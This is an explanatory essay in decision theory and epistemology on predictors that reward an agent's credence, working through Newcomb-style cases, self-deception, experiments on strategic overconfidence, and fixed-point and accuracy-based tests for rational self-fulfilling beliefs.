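# Whose Credence Should a Predictor Reward: the Agent's Own or a Perfectly Rational Agent's?

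## What does it mean for a predictor to reward how sure someone is?

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7 expects rain but would not be very surprised by a dry day. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, mostly treats credences as inputs. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its credence that the outcome will happen, then adds up the results. It picks the option with the highest total, and any money it receives results from that choice.

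In some decision problems, the payoff depends instead on someone's credence, or how sure they are of something. A predictor, which reliably foresees what an agent will do or believe, sets the agent's payoff beforehand. It pays more the surer that someone is, usually about what the agent is about to do. The problem has to specify whose credence counts. If it is the agent's own, an agent who deceives itself can earn more than one who sees itself accurately. An obvious fix is to use the credence that a perfectly rational agent would have in the same situation, but it is unclear which agent that is.

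### Newcomb's problem

These puzzles descend from one that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands in front of two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. She has since left. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

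According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The agent can no longer change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it contains, so CDT recommends two-boxing. The predictor will usually have foreseen this, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the expected payoffs for an agent who is 95% confident that the prediction is right. One-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = £950,000, and two-boxing has one of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = £51,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

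Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum. If the procedure outputs "one-box", the predictor's model does too and the predictor fills the box, so an agent following FDT also one-boxes.

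Philosophers have argued about the problem for more than fifty years without resolving it. FDT is the newest of the three theories, and its details are the least settled. Schwarz criticizes it, and even a sympathetic post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, grants that it may be under-defined and tries to build better-defined variants.

### A share of the prize

The all-or-nothing prize in Newcomb's problem suits an agent whose choice is settled in advance better than one who plans to flip a coin. According to the LessWrong reference page *Newcomb's Problem*, Newcomb's original rule was that the predictor leaves the box empty for agents who flip a coin. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) cites the same rule from a note in Nozick's paper. The LessWrong page objects that this rule makes the prize depend on how an agent decides, and suggests assuming instead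 that the predictor can also foresee the coin flip.

There is a gentler way to treat randomizers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, supposes that the predictor knows only the probability p that the agent will one-box, and fills the box with that same probability. The agent one-boxes and finds the million with probability p², two-boxes with the million there with probability p(1 − p), and two-boxes with the opaque box empty with probability (1 − p)². In the remaining case it leaves the $1,000 and finds nothing. The expected payoff is

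1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

The squared terms cancel. For an agent who one-boxes a fifth of the time, the formula gives $200,000 + $800 = $200,800. Each percentage point added to the probability of one-boxing is worth another $9,990, so the best policy is to one-box for certain, and deciding by coin doesn't avoid the puzzle.

A simple variation drops the lottery and puts the fraction p of the million in the box. Participants in online discussions have proposed this several times, apparently each for their own reasons. One was considering a game in which a predictor gives a prize to people who, by its calculations, would pay a fee. If physics is not deterministic, even complete knowledge of someone's present state might not reveal whether they will pay. The participant suggested that a predictor that finds probability p of compliance should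 pay share p of the prize, and that the rest of the argument would then work as before. Another imagined a brain sensitive to quantum noise, and would have given half the million to a person who decides by quantum coin. A third wanted the reward to rise linearly with the predicted probability, so that players could graph how much their wavering cost them.

One participant complained that a predictor who pays out shares is playing a different game, since Newcomb's predictor may only fill the box or leave it empty. That is true, but paying in shares removes an incentive to randomize. In another discussion, someone proposed rolling dice so as to one-box 51% of the time and two-box the other 49%. If the predictor simply backs the likelier act, the box is always full and the plan earns $1,000,490 on average, slightly more than always one-boxing. The reply was that the planner risks a million to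 gain a thousand, because a predictor with even a slight tendency to guess the other way would ruin the plan. A proportional prize makes that reply unnecessary, since the plan then earns $510,490 on average, about half of what always one-boxing earns.

The expected payoff is the same whether the agent gets a p chance of the million or a fraction p of the million for sure, but the spread of payoffs differs. With p at 0.2, the agent gets nothing 16% of the time under Aaronson's rule and $1,001,000 another 16% of the time. A proportional prize pays either $200,000 or $201,000.

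In all these proposals, p is the probability that the agent will act in a certain way, as calculated by a competent predictor, not by the agent. Replacing this probability with the agent's credence about itself is more than a small change of wording, because the agent's credence need not match the probability, whereas a well-informed observer's would.

### Paying for acts and paying for beliefs

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor rewards the agent for an act it predicts the agent will perform. The agent's beliefs about itself matter only insofar as they affect what it does. Someone who was sure they would two-box, but then predictably one-boxed, would get the million.

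Now suppose that the predictor pays Ben a million dollars times his credence that it will rain in Lima tomorrow. This rewards a credence about an outside fact. Ben would like to be certain of rain, but his wanting to be certain doesn't affect the weather, and anyone can consult the forecasts and weather records that bear on the question. It is fairly clear what he should believe, and the payment is clearly not evidence of rain.

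A reward for a credence about the agent's own act is harder to think about. Much of the evidence consists of the agent's habits and intentions. The agent is still deciding, and what it expects to do may influence what it does. An agent who is paid for being sure that it will leave some money behind benefits from holding that belief and has some control over whether the belief comes true.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish fair problems from unfair ones in a way that may bear on this question. They think it unfair for a problem to reward or punish agents directly for their decision procedures, as when a predictor enriches exactly those agents that always pick the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. They consider it fair to reward agents for predictions of their acts, since an agent only needs to predictably act in the right way to get the money. In a fair problem, in this sense, the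 payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, not on how it thinks. This idea of fairness is disputed, and *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends it against objections.

A predictor can also reward things that are neither acts nor procedures. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a forum post, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that one might envy somebody's genes if a predictor rewarded genes, and it also considers a demon that scans brains for rationality. Credences fall somewhere between genes and acts. People have no say in their genes, but they have some say in what they believe, through what they attend to and how carefully they reason. Still, they can't adopt a belief the way they can pick up a box. By the definition above, a problem that pays for the agent's own credence is not fair, because two agents who act alike in every circumstance may get different sums.

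Aaronson argues that a predictor that can foresee an agent's choices could also know its credences. An agent can let its choice depend on any passing thought, such as whether the words in its head have an odd number of letters. So whoever can reliably predict the choice must also be able to predict the thoughts, and presumably how sure the agent is. A commenter on his post doubted this, because a predictor that only has to predict which boxes the agent takes may need to model only a small part of the brain. The doubt seems reasonable, but we can still stipulate that the predictor knows the agent's credence, as Schwarz's textbook does when it has the predictor scan the agent's brain the night before.

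### Ann, Ben and the sealed box

In a simplified version of the problem, $1,000 lies in the open beside a sealed box. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 × x in the box, where x is a credence that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind. The agent gets the box either way and decides only whether to take the $1,000 as well. An agent who leaves the $1,000 therefore gets $1,000,000x, and one who takes it gets $1,000,000x + $1,000.

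Ann and Ben each face this choice. They behave alike: each leaves the $1,000 in 20% of such cases. They differ in their self-credence, which is the credence an agent actually holds about its own coming choice. Ann's is 0.95. She thinks of herself as a person who leaves the money, and her record has not disturbed the thought. Ben's is 0.20. (The 0.95 in the textbook sum above was confidence in the predictor. Ann's 0.95 is confidence in Ann.)

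The value of x for Ben, who leaves the $1,000 on 20% of occasions, depends on whether the predictor can foresee those occasions. In an online exchange about an agent who two-boxes 99% of the time, one participant pointed out that a predictor could write "two-boxer" every time and be wrong in only 1% of cases. It would score better than a detailed simulation with a 10% error rate, yet have no ability to spot the exceptions. Another answered that unusual acts have causes just as usual ones do, so a good enough predictor could foresee them. Both kinds of predictor are possible. One that relies only on Ben's record would set x at 0.20 on every occasion, while one that foresees the exceptions would set it at 1 when Ben was going to leave the $1,000 and at 0 otherwise. Ben's average takings are $200,800 either way, because the prize is proportional to x and x averages 0.20 in both cases. But he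 could learn a lot about what is in the box from his own choice if the predictor foresees the exceptions, and nothing if it uses only the record. For simplicity, we can suppose for now that nothing marks out in advance the occasions on which Ann or Ben will leave the money, so the record is the best evidence there is.

The case also differs from Newcomb's problem in what the decision theories recommend. If x is the agent's own self-credence, and the agent knows that credence, then it knows what is in the sealed box before it chooses. Ben would know that his holds $200,000. Picking up the $1,000 would then give him no evidence that the box holds less, so EDT joins CDT in recommending that he pick it up. FDT's recommendation depends on whether the procedure that produces Ben's choice also produces the credence that the predictor rewarded. If the two come from unconnected parts of him, FDT also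 recommends picking up the $1,000.

The description of the case defines x as a credence without specifying whose. It could be the stated credence, which the agent reports when the predictor asks. Ann's x would then be whatever she writes. The stated credence may differ from the one the agent holds, since Ben could write 1 on the predictor's form and still believe 0.20. Alternatively, x could be the credence the agent holds, which the predictor must read from the agent's mind and which a false report can't change. Ann's x would then be 0.95, and her box would contain $950,000. Finally, x could be the ideal credence, the one a perfectly rational agent would have in the situation. That could mean either a rational agent estimating what Ann will do or a rational agent in Ann's place estimating what it will do itself. The description doesn't yet determine a number for the ideal credence.

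## Why does paying for the agent's own credence reward self-deception?

Suppose that x, the credence that fixes the contents of the sealed box, is the agent's self-credence. Ann's is 0.95, so her box holds $950,000. She also picks up the $1,000 in 80% of cases, so her expected payoff is

$950,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $950,800.

Ben, with his self-credence of 0.20, expects $200,800. He and Ann take the $1,000 equally often, so their behavior doesn't explain the $750,000 difference in what they expect. The difference arises because Ben's self-credence is accurate while Ann's is 0.75 too high, so the predictor in effect pays her $10,000 for each hundredth of her error.

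Under this payment rule, what the agent does hardly affects how much they get. Someone who leaves the $1,000 in 95% of cases, and knows it, expects $950,050, which is $750 less than Ann. Someone who always leaves the money but has a credence of only 0.20 that they will gets $200,000, slightly less than Ben. When the prize depended on a competent predictor's estimate, each percentage point added to the probability of leaving the money raised the expected payout by $9,990. Here, if the credence stays the same, each added point lowers it by $10.

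The same result holds for any payment rule that rises with the agent's credence and ignores whether the agent really leaves the money. Let R(c) be the payment for a credence of c, and let q be the actual chance that the agent leaves the money. An accurate agent has c = q and receives R(q), which is less than R(1) whenever q is below 1. Certainty therefore pays best whatever the truth is, and even a slight overestimate of q pays slightly more than accuracy. If the predictor paid $1,000,000 × c², for example, Ben's box would hold $40,000 and Ann's $902,500, but certainty would still earn the full $1,000,000. Overestimating pays because R doesn't depend on q, and a penalty for error would make the payment depend on it.

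An agent's beliefs may also affect its actions, so q may change with c. In this example that can't make much difference, because Ben's actions change his payoff by at most $1,000. If becoming certain made him always leave the money, he would lose $800 and gain $800,000. However his beliefs affect his behaviour, his most profitable credence is within a thousandth of 1.

The predictor pays for a high credence whatever its origin, so Ann need not have deceived herself. She may just have a poor memory. Self-deception becomes relevant when someone like Ben, who sees himself accurately, wants what Ann has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) minimally defines a self-deceiver as someone who seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite contrary evidence, because of some motive or emotion, and who may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. A credence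 of 0.95 is not exactly true or false, so this section uses "deluded belief" to mean a credence that the agent's evidence does not support, even allowing for the effects of holding it. The last condition excludes beliefs that make themselves true. Ann's credence is deluded because she ignores her record.

### Saying it and believing it

If the predictor bases the payment on the stated credence, Ben doesn't need to delude himself. He can write 1 on the form and expect $1,000,800, and so can Ann. The predictor then pays the same amount to everyone who is willing to lie, and only honest people lose money.

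If the predictor goes by the credence Ben actually holds, his box would contain more than $200,000 only if his conviction were real, which is why this is the version of the problem that rewards self-deception.

In many real cases, people respond both to what someone says and to signs of what they believe. An interviewer hears a candidate's claims and also watches for hesitation, so lying helps the candidate somewhat, but sincere conviction may help more. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves for this reason, becoming more confident than they should be because it helps them persuade or deceive others.

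People can also misstate their credences without lying. Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* that people know their own credences only imperfectly, and that nobody can reliably feel the difference between two credences that diverge at the ninth decimal place. They describe Jane, who has credence 1/2 that it will rain but is only 50% sure that she has that credence. She is offered a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is not 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is. By her lights the bet has an expected value of 50 cents, but she is certain to lose it because her credence is in fact 1/2. Similarly, if Ben is unsure of his self-credence, he is unsure what is in his box, and an error of 0.01 in an honest report would be worth $10,000 if the predictor goes by reports.

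### Hostile and friendly telepaths

Two forum posts that the *Newcomb's Problem* page lists as related discussions describe how people behave around others who can partly read their minds. Valentine's "The Hostile Telepaths Problem" (October 2024) is about mind readers who can tell when someone isn't thinking what the mind reader wants, and who punish them for it. A mild example is a parent who insists that a child really mean an apology. *The Friendly Telepath Problems* (Zarncke, 2026) summarizes two defences. People can hide their thoughts from the telepath through silence, privacy or misdirection, or they can make the thoughts hard for themselves to find, since nobody can punish them for something they don't know. Valentine's post is mostly about the second.

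A predictor who pays for the credence the agent actually holds is like such a telepath, but gives a prize instead of a punishment. If the predictor reads minds perfectly, Ben can't hide his credence of 0.20, so his only option is to change it. This is harder than the child's task, because the child may avoid punishment just by not noticing a resentful thought, while Ben has to become convinced of something.

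Zarncke writes about friendly telepaths, such as caregivers or teammates who read people in order to cooperate with them. Reading people helps them only if people can't easily change what they feel. If everyone could change their fear at will, "I'm scared" would be weaker evidence of danger and more of a bargaining move. Zarncke therefore distinguishes privacy from two other limits, not fully knowing what drives you and being unable to change your motives on demand. He thinks both limits can make a person more trustworthy, because people who can't see why they behave predictably can't systematically change that behavior.

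The same reasoning applies to credences. If everyone could set their self-credence at will, they would all set it to 1 and the predictor would learn nothing from it. If Ben can't set his at will, it remains informative, but he can't collect the extra money. The posts rely on everyday observation, not experiments. They make it plausible that people delude themselves under this kind of pressure, but they don't show how often or by how much.

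### Can someone become sure for money?

Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that nobody can simply choose to believe something, and that this isn't just a limit of human psychology. To believe something is to take it to be true. People who could acquire beliefs at will could do so regardless of the truth, and if they knew they had done so, they could hardly go on regarding the result as a belief about how things are. Ben would have to hold a credence of 0.95 while knowing that it came from his wish for $750,000. The argument is less persuasive if the person forgets where the belief came from, and Williams himself discussed roundabout ways of acquiring beliefs, such as hypnosis.

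Ben might seem to have an easier way to become sure that he will leave the $1,000, which is to decide to leave it. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber gives the example of a television viewer who comes to believe that they will soon be watching channel seven by deciding to press 7 on the remote. Nobody thinks this belief is irrational.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) suggests that he couldn't. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would cause a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning if the person had the intention at midnight, and the person is then free not to drink. Anyone who understands the offer can foresee that by the afternoon they will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how they could sincerely intend to. Reaber suggests in a note that the puzzle may count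 against the television example too, if the decision comes well before the button press.

Ben has the same difficulty. He must have decided to leave the $1,000 by the time the predictor reads his mind, but the money will still be there afterwards, when leaving it can't add anything to the box. Unlike the viewer, who expects to go on wanting channel seven, Ben expects to have a reason to change his mind. The parallel isn't exact, because Kavka's billionaire pays for an intention and Ben's predictor pays for a belief. These can differ, since people are often sure they will do things they don't intend to do, such as oversleep.

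Ben could also change his incentives by signing a contract to pay a friend $2,000 if he takes the $1,000. He would then have a good reason to leave it, could be practically certain that he would, and would get about $1,000,000 without deceiving himself. Even so, an agent who had no contract but was certain he would leave the $1,000, and still took it as often as before, would average $800 more.

If Ben can't arrange this, he has to work on his beliefs. According to *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, the central problem for philosophers is how someone who believes one thing could intentionally cause themselves to believe another. *Self-deception Beyond Speculation* (Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra, 2025) reviews two paradoxes. The self-deceiver seems to need to hold two incompatible beliefs at once, and to carry out a plan without being aware of it. One response divides the mind into parts that can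 hold different beliefs. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues instead that self-deception is usually not intentional. On his account, a motive biases how someone judges the evidence, and they never need to hold both beliefs.

Mele's account fits degrees of belief well. Ben's credence can rise from 0.20 to 0.30 just because he gives favourable evidence slightly too much weight, without his holding contradictory beliefs. The change would be worth $100,000.

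One way to do this is to manufacture favourable evidence. Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra describe a 1984 experiment in which Quattrone and Tversky had people hold their hands in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The researchers then told them that exercise changes cold tolerance in a way that reveals an inborn heart condition. Some heard that a bad heart raises tolerance, and others that it lowers it. After a minute of exercise, most people's tolerance changed in the direction that meant good news, though changing their test result couldn't improve their hearts. Ben might similarly leave a few small sums lying around and count this as proof of his character. But the review also reports the criticism that people's behaviour in such early studies doesn't establish what they believed.

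In later studies by Chance and colleagues and others, half the participants took a test with access to the answers, then predicted their score on a second test that they knew would come without answers. They predicted higher scores than people who never had the answers, and seem to have treated their first score as a sign of ability. This resembles Ann's mistake more closely than the cold-water study does, although the experimenters did not pay for high predictions.

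### Experiments on profitable overconfidence

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tests whether a chance of profit changes what people believe. The experimenters gave 288 people an intelligence test of 15 visual pattern puzzles and compared each person's score with those of three others. They told 144 of the participants that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face meetings that they had done well. The other 144 did not yet know about the meetings.

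Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two of their group of four. To elicit sincere answers, the experimenters kept them confidential and paid for them in a way that rewarded honesty. Participants named the chance of winning at which a €3 lottery would appeal to them as much as receiving €3 if they had placed in the top two. The lottery's actual chance of winning was then drawn at random, and participants received whichever prize their answer implied they preferred. Exaggerating could therefore only leave them with the prize they thought they were less likely to win.

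The people who expected to persuade someone estimated 62.0% on average, against 57.8% in the control group. Half of all participants place in the top two, so both groups were overconfident on average, but the prospect of profit added 4.2 percentage points. This first result was fragile (p = 0.049), and excluding one very pessimistic member of the control group makes it insignificant at the 5% level. In a follow-up with 400 new participants, the same researchers found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4% (p = 0.006).

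They also tested whether the extra confidence helped candidates persuade employers. Before the meetings, each candidate saw a ball that the computer had drawn from one of two urns. It was black with probability 75% for people in the top two and 25% for everyone else. Some people therefore received misleadingly good or bad news at random, which let the researchers separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. Candidates then told each employer, in one sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about 0.32 points. Most of this effect remained after the researchers controlled for the number the candidate stated, so the employers were apparently also responding to the candidate's manner.

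A separate team, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), found much the same pattern in *Strategically delusional*. They paid some participants for accurate beliefs about their test performance and others for convincing a group that they had performed well. Participants who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate themselves. When they could gather information about their performance, they searched in ways that tended to bring them positive feedback. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive. This kind of selective attention seems a more realistic method for Ben than an act of will.

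Outside the laboratory, *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied debating competitions that assign speakers to a side at random. Speakers came to believe factual claims that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour of debate and when the payment for accuracy was ten times larger. *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)* (Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data from 473 debaters at four competitions. After 15 minutes of preparation, the factual beliefs of speakers for and against a motion differed by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, or about 6 after adjusting for their earlier beliefs. Beliefs shifted among speakers who argued for a motion, but not clearly among those who argued against it. The reanalysis confirms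 the original calculations for the debates, but it isn't a new experiment and doesn't cover the 2019 study.

It is less certain that these people deceived themselves in order to persuade. Perhaps anyone who spends time on the arguments for one side comes to believe it a little more. Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, tested this by comparing people paid to write persuasive messages with people paid only to summarize the arguments. Zhang and Rand (2025) conclude, in the words of their title, that *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. The predictor's payment is the same either way, since it rewards a raised credence however the agent came by it.

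The experiments make it fairly credible that money can shift the credences people actually hold, but the shifts are small. A shift of 4.2 points in Ben's self-credence would earn him $42,000, and a shift of 6.4 points would earn him $64,000, while Ann's error is 75 points. The participants also had only vague evidence about what they were judging, which was how they had done on a test. Ben knows his record, so he would probably find it harder to deceive himself.

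### Refusing free evidence

In ordinary decisions, an agent has no reason to avoid free information. Frank Ramsey was the first to prove the standard theorem that an agent who will then choose the act it considers best never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. The evidence either leaves the agent's choice unchanged, in which case the agent loses nothing, or changes it to an act that now looks better.

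Reaber points out that this reasoning can fail when beliefs have effects that don't pass through the agent's actions. He imagines a mind reader who vows to kill you if your credence in some proposition comes close to 0 or 1, and then offers to tell you whether it is true. If you value your life, you should decline. One could reply that this evidence isn't free, but Reaber notes that it is hard to define "cost-free" in a way that excludes such cases without making the theorem trivial.

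Suppose Ann has never seen her record, and her credence of 0.95 is reasonable given what she knows. Someone offers to show her the record before the predictor reads her mind. An observer who knows what is in it would tell her to refuse, because looking would lower her credence to 0.20 and cost her $750,000. The information wouldn't help her choose, either, since taking the $1,000 adds the same amount whatever the box contains.

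Ann can't see it that way. Say she thinks there is a 15/16 chance that the record will make her certain that she leaves the money, and a 1/16 chance that it will lower her credence to 0.20. These possibilities average out to 0.95, as they must if her credences are coherent. Under the proportional payment, she expects 15/16 × $1,000,000 + 1/16 × $200,000 = $950,000 from looking, which is what she gets if she doesn't look, so she should be indifferent. If she is anxious to avoid the record, this suggests that she already suspects what is in it, which is the partial awareness of the truth in the encyclopedia's definition.

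Ann would have a good reason to refuse under a different payment rule. Suppose the predictor puts in $1,000,000 if her credence is at least 0.9 and nothing otherwise. If she doesn't look, she is sure to get the money. If she looks, she has a 1/16 chance of losing it, so her expected prize falls to $937,500. She should therefore pay up to $62,500 not to see the record, even though she is not deluded and her credence fits all the evidence she has.

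Refusing evidence in this way can preserve a high credence but can't create one. Ben already knows his record, so he gains nothing by not looking at it. He could reread only the favourable pages, but a coherent agent would allow for the skipped pages and end up no more confident than before. Selective attention raises Ben's credence only if he fails to do this.

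## When does a rewarded belief make itself true?

Ann is sure that she will leave the $1,000, but being sure doesn't make her more likely to leave it. Other people are right to be confident because their confidence changes what happens. For example, a speaker who expects to do well may do well partly because of that expectation. A predictor who pays for confidence pays both kinds of people, so a test to tell them apart would help.

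Reaber imagines a mind reader who reads your credence c in some proposition A at a set time, then gives A a chance f(c) of being true. Here f can be any function from credences to chances, and you know which one it is. A more ordinary example is asking out a classmate, Laila, who can tell from your manner whether you think she will say yes. The function f slopes upward if she likes confidence and downward if she finds it annoying.

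Reaber's main claim is that a rational agent's credence c in A must be a fixed point of f, meaning that c = f(c), where f(c) is the chance A has when the agent's credence is c. Suppose your credence is 0.7 and f(0.7) is 0.4. You know your own credence and the rule, so you know that the chance of A is 0.4. It is therefore irrational for you to be 70% confident in A.

He also gives a more formal argument, based on David Lewis's Principal Principle. Roughly, this principle requires your credence in A, given that the chance of A is some number, to be that number. If P stands for your credences, and P(A) = c, then

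P(A) = P(A, given that P(A) = c) = P(A, given that the chance of A is f(c) and P(A) = c) = f(c).

The first step holds because you are certain of your credence, and supposing something you are already certain of changes nothing. The second holds because you know the rule, so you know which chance goes with that credence. The last step applies the Principal Principle.

The argument assumes that you know your own credence exactly, which people rarely do. Without that assumption, Reaber requires only that your credence equal your expectation of f. This makes little difference if f is a straight line. For example, someone who thinks their credence is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 expects the same chance as someone who knows it is 0.5.

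### Testing Ann's credence

In Ann's case, A is the proposition that she will leave the $1,000. We can treat her psychology, instead of a mind reader, as setting the chance of A, so f(c) is the chance that she leaves the money when her credence is c. Her record suggests that this chance is 0.2 whatever her credence is. The only fixed point is therefore 0.2, and her credence of 0.95 fails the test.

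Her credence might have affected her behavior more than it did. The table compares her actual case with three others in which the effect is different.

| Effect of confidence | f(c) | Chance of leaving at c = 0.20 | Chance of leaving at c = 0.95 | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Helps somewhat | 0.1 + 0.8c | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| Exaggerates any leaning | 3c² − 2c³ | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
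| Sets the chance exactly | c | 0.20 | 0.95 | Every credence |

In the second row, solving c = 0.1 + 0.8c gives 0.2c = 0.1, so the only rational credence is 0.5. At 0.95, Ann would leave the money 86% of the time. Her confidence would account for most of that 86%, but it would still be 9 points too high. If she noticed this and lowered her credence to 0.86, she would leave the money only 78.8% of the time. Each correction removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, and she can't rationally stop before she gets there. Someone can therefore be deluded even when their belief does a lot to make itself true. Ann's delusion still pays, since correcting her credence to 0.5 would reduce the money in her box by $450,000.

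The third row gives the opposite result. Anyone who leans toward leaving the money leaves it even more reliably than they expect, so Ann's 0.95 would be slightly too low. Ben's 0.20 would be about 10 points too high. Whether a credence is deluded depends on what happens when the agent holds it, so its size and the money it earns are not enough to determine this.

If f has no fixed point, every credence fails the test. This can happen only if f is discontinuous, because a continuous f always has a fixed point.

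So far, the credence has caused the outcome. Reaber thinks the same requirement may apply to what he calls "Newcombian" feedback, where a predictor foresees your credence and has already set the chance accordingly. Suppose the predictor foresaw how confident Ann would be that a second box is full, and filled it with that probability. Her confidence can't now affect the box, but it is evidence about whether the box is full. If her credence is 0.3, the chance is 30%, and the same holds for any other credence, so every credence is a fixed point. Reaber says little more about such cases, but his formal argument doesn't depend on the direction of causation.

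### Rewards paid in accuracy

The predictor pays Ann in money, which has no bearing on whether her belief is reasonable. A reward of more accurate beliefs is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Hilary Greaves described several cases of this kind in 2013, and *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, by Konek and Levinstein, discusses three of them.

In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x, so the only fixed point is 0.5. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed, so every credence is a fixed point.

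In Imps, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the child in front of her is there. If she is certain of what she sees, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, but if she manages to be certain that no child is there, all ten will come out.

One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). If Emily believes what she sees, she makes no error about the first child, but her best credence for each of the other ten is 0.5, which is always 0.5 away from the truth, so her total is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she denies that the first child is there, she is completely wrong about that child but completely right about the other ten, so her total is 1. Other measures may not favor the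 denial in this exact case, but Konek and Levinstein note that one can construct a similar case for any of them.

This is a problem for philosophers who hold that accuracy is what makes credences good and that the rules of rational belief are means to it. Their view seems to imply that Emily should deny what she can plainly see. Her false belief makes ten other beliefs true, but not itself. By Reaber's test, her denial is deluded because the child is there whatever she believes, which means f is constant at 1 for that proposition.

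Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves conflates the act of adopting a credence with the state of having it. In an example they take from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. An act is good if it makes the world match what the agent wants, whereas a belief is good if it matches the world.

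If Emily cares only about accuracy, adopting the false belief is her best option. But she is then certain that there is no child in front of her, although her evidence shows that there is one. Given that evidence, she should think that credences of 1 for all eleven children would fit the world better than her own credences do. On Konek and Levinstein's account, an agent is irrational if she prefers some other epistemic state to her own, or ought to prefer one given her evidence.

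Emily couldn't benefit from this advice, because as soon as she believed in the first child, the other ten would have only a 50% chance of coming out. Konek and Levinstein accept this. They compare her to someone who wants to give their partner a welcome present and buys socks, along with a pill that makes the partner want socks. The gift reliably matches what the partner wants, but in the wrong way.

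Their account gives the same results as the fixed-point test. Only 0.5 is rational in Promotion, any credence is rational in Leap, and Emily must believe that the child is there. The account needs its reference to evidence because if Emily were convinced that the child wasn't there, and judged everything by her own credences, she would see nothing wrong with them. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle that someone who knows the chances must use them, rather than their own credences, to estimate how accurate a state is. They admit that this principle is not fully general, because the children could instead reward false beliefs about the chances themselves.

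Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, agrees that beliefs should fit the world and not reshape it, but thinks this conflicts with the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. Comparing Emily's state with a better one means asking how accurate some credences would be in a world where nobody holds them. Carr argues that we can ask this about credences as mathematical objects, but that it can't be a way of pursuing accurate beliefs, since nobody would have those beliefs. If Carr is right, Konek and Levinstein can't justify their verdicts by the value of accuracy alone, but the verdicts are still right, and they are enough to tell deluded beliefs from self-fulfilling ones.

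### Becoming sure without new evidence

Carr's main example is similar to Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Someone who wants only accuracy should become certain that they will do it or certain that they won't, because either credence will then be exactly right, while a credence of 0.5 will be off by 0.5 whatever happens. Greaves finds it intuitive that only credences of 0 and 1 are rational in such a case.

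Carr disagrees. You might have good evidence, from watching yourself or from a brain scan, that you are the sort of person who stays uncertain in these situations. The teacher's information is also symmetrical between success and failure, so it would be odd if it ruled out a credence of 0.5. And it would be strange for one body of evidence to support certainty of success and certainty of failure, but nothing in between.

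These arguments convincingly defend middling credences. It is less clear whether someone may move from one fixed point to another without new evidence. Suppose that whatever credence Ben has that he will leave the $1,000 becomes his chance of leaving it, as in the last row of the table. His credence is 0.20, and he leaves the money 20% of the time. One evening he becomes certain that he will leave it. He does, and finds $1,000,000 in the box. On Konek and Levinstein's account, he was rational both before and after the change.

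On Carr's view, the change itself is suspect. Under conditionalization, the standard theory of updating, your credence after learning something should equal your earlier credence on the supposition that it was true. If your credence in the handstand was 0.5 on the supposition of the teacher's rule, it should be 0.5 once you learn the rule. Ben has learned nothing new, so by the same reasoning he should stay at 0.20.

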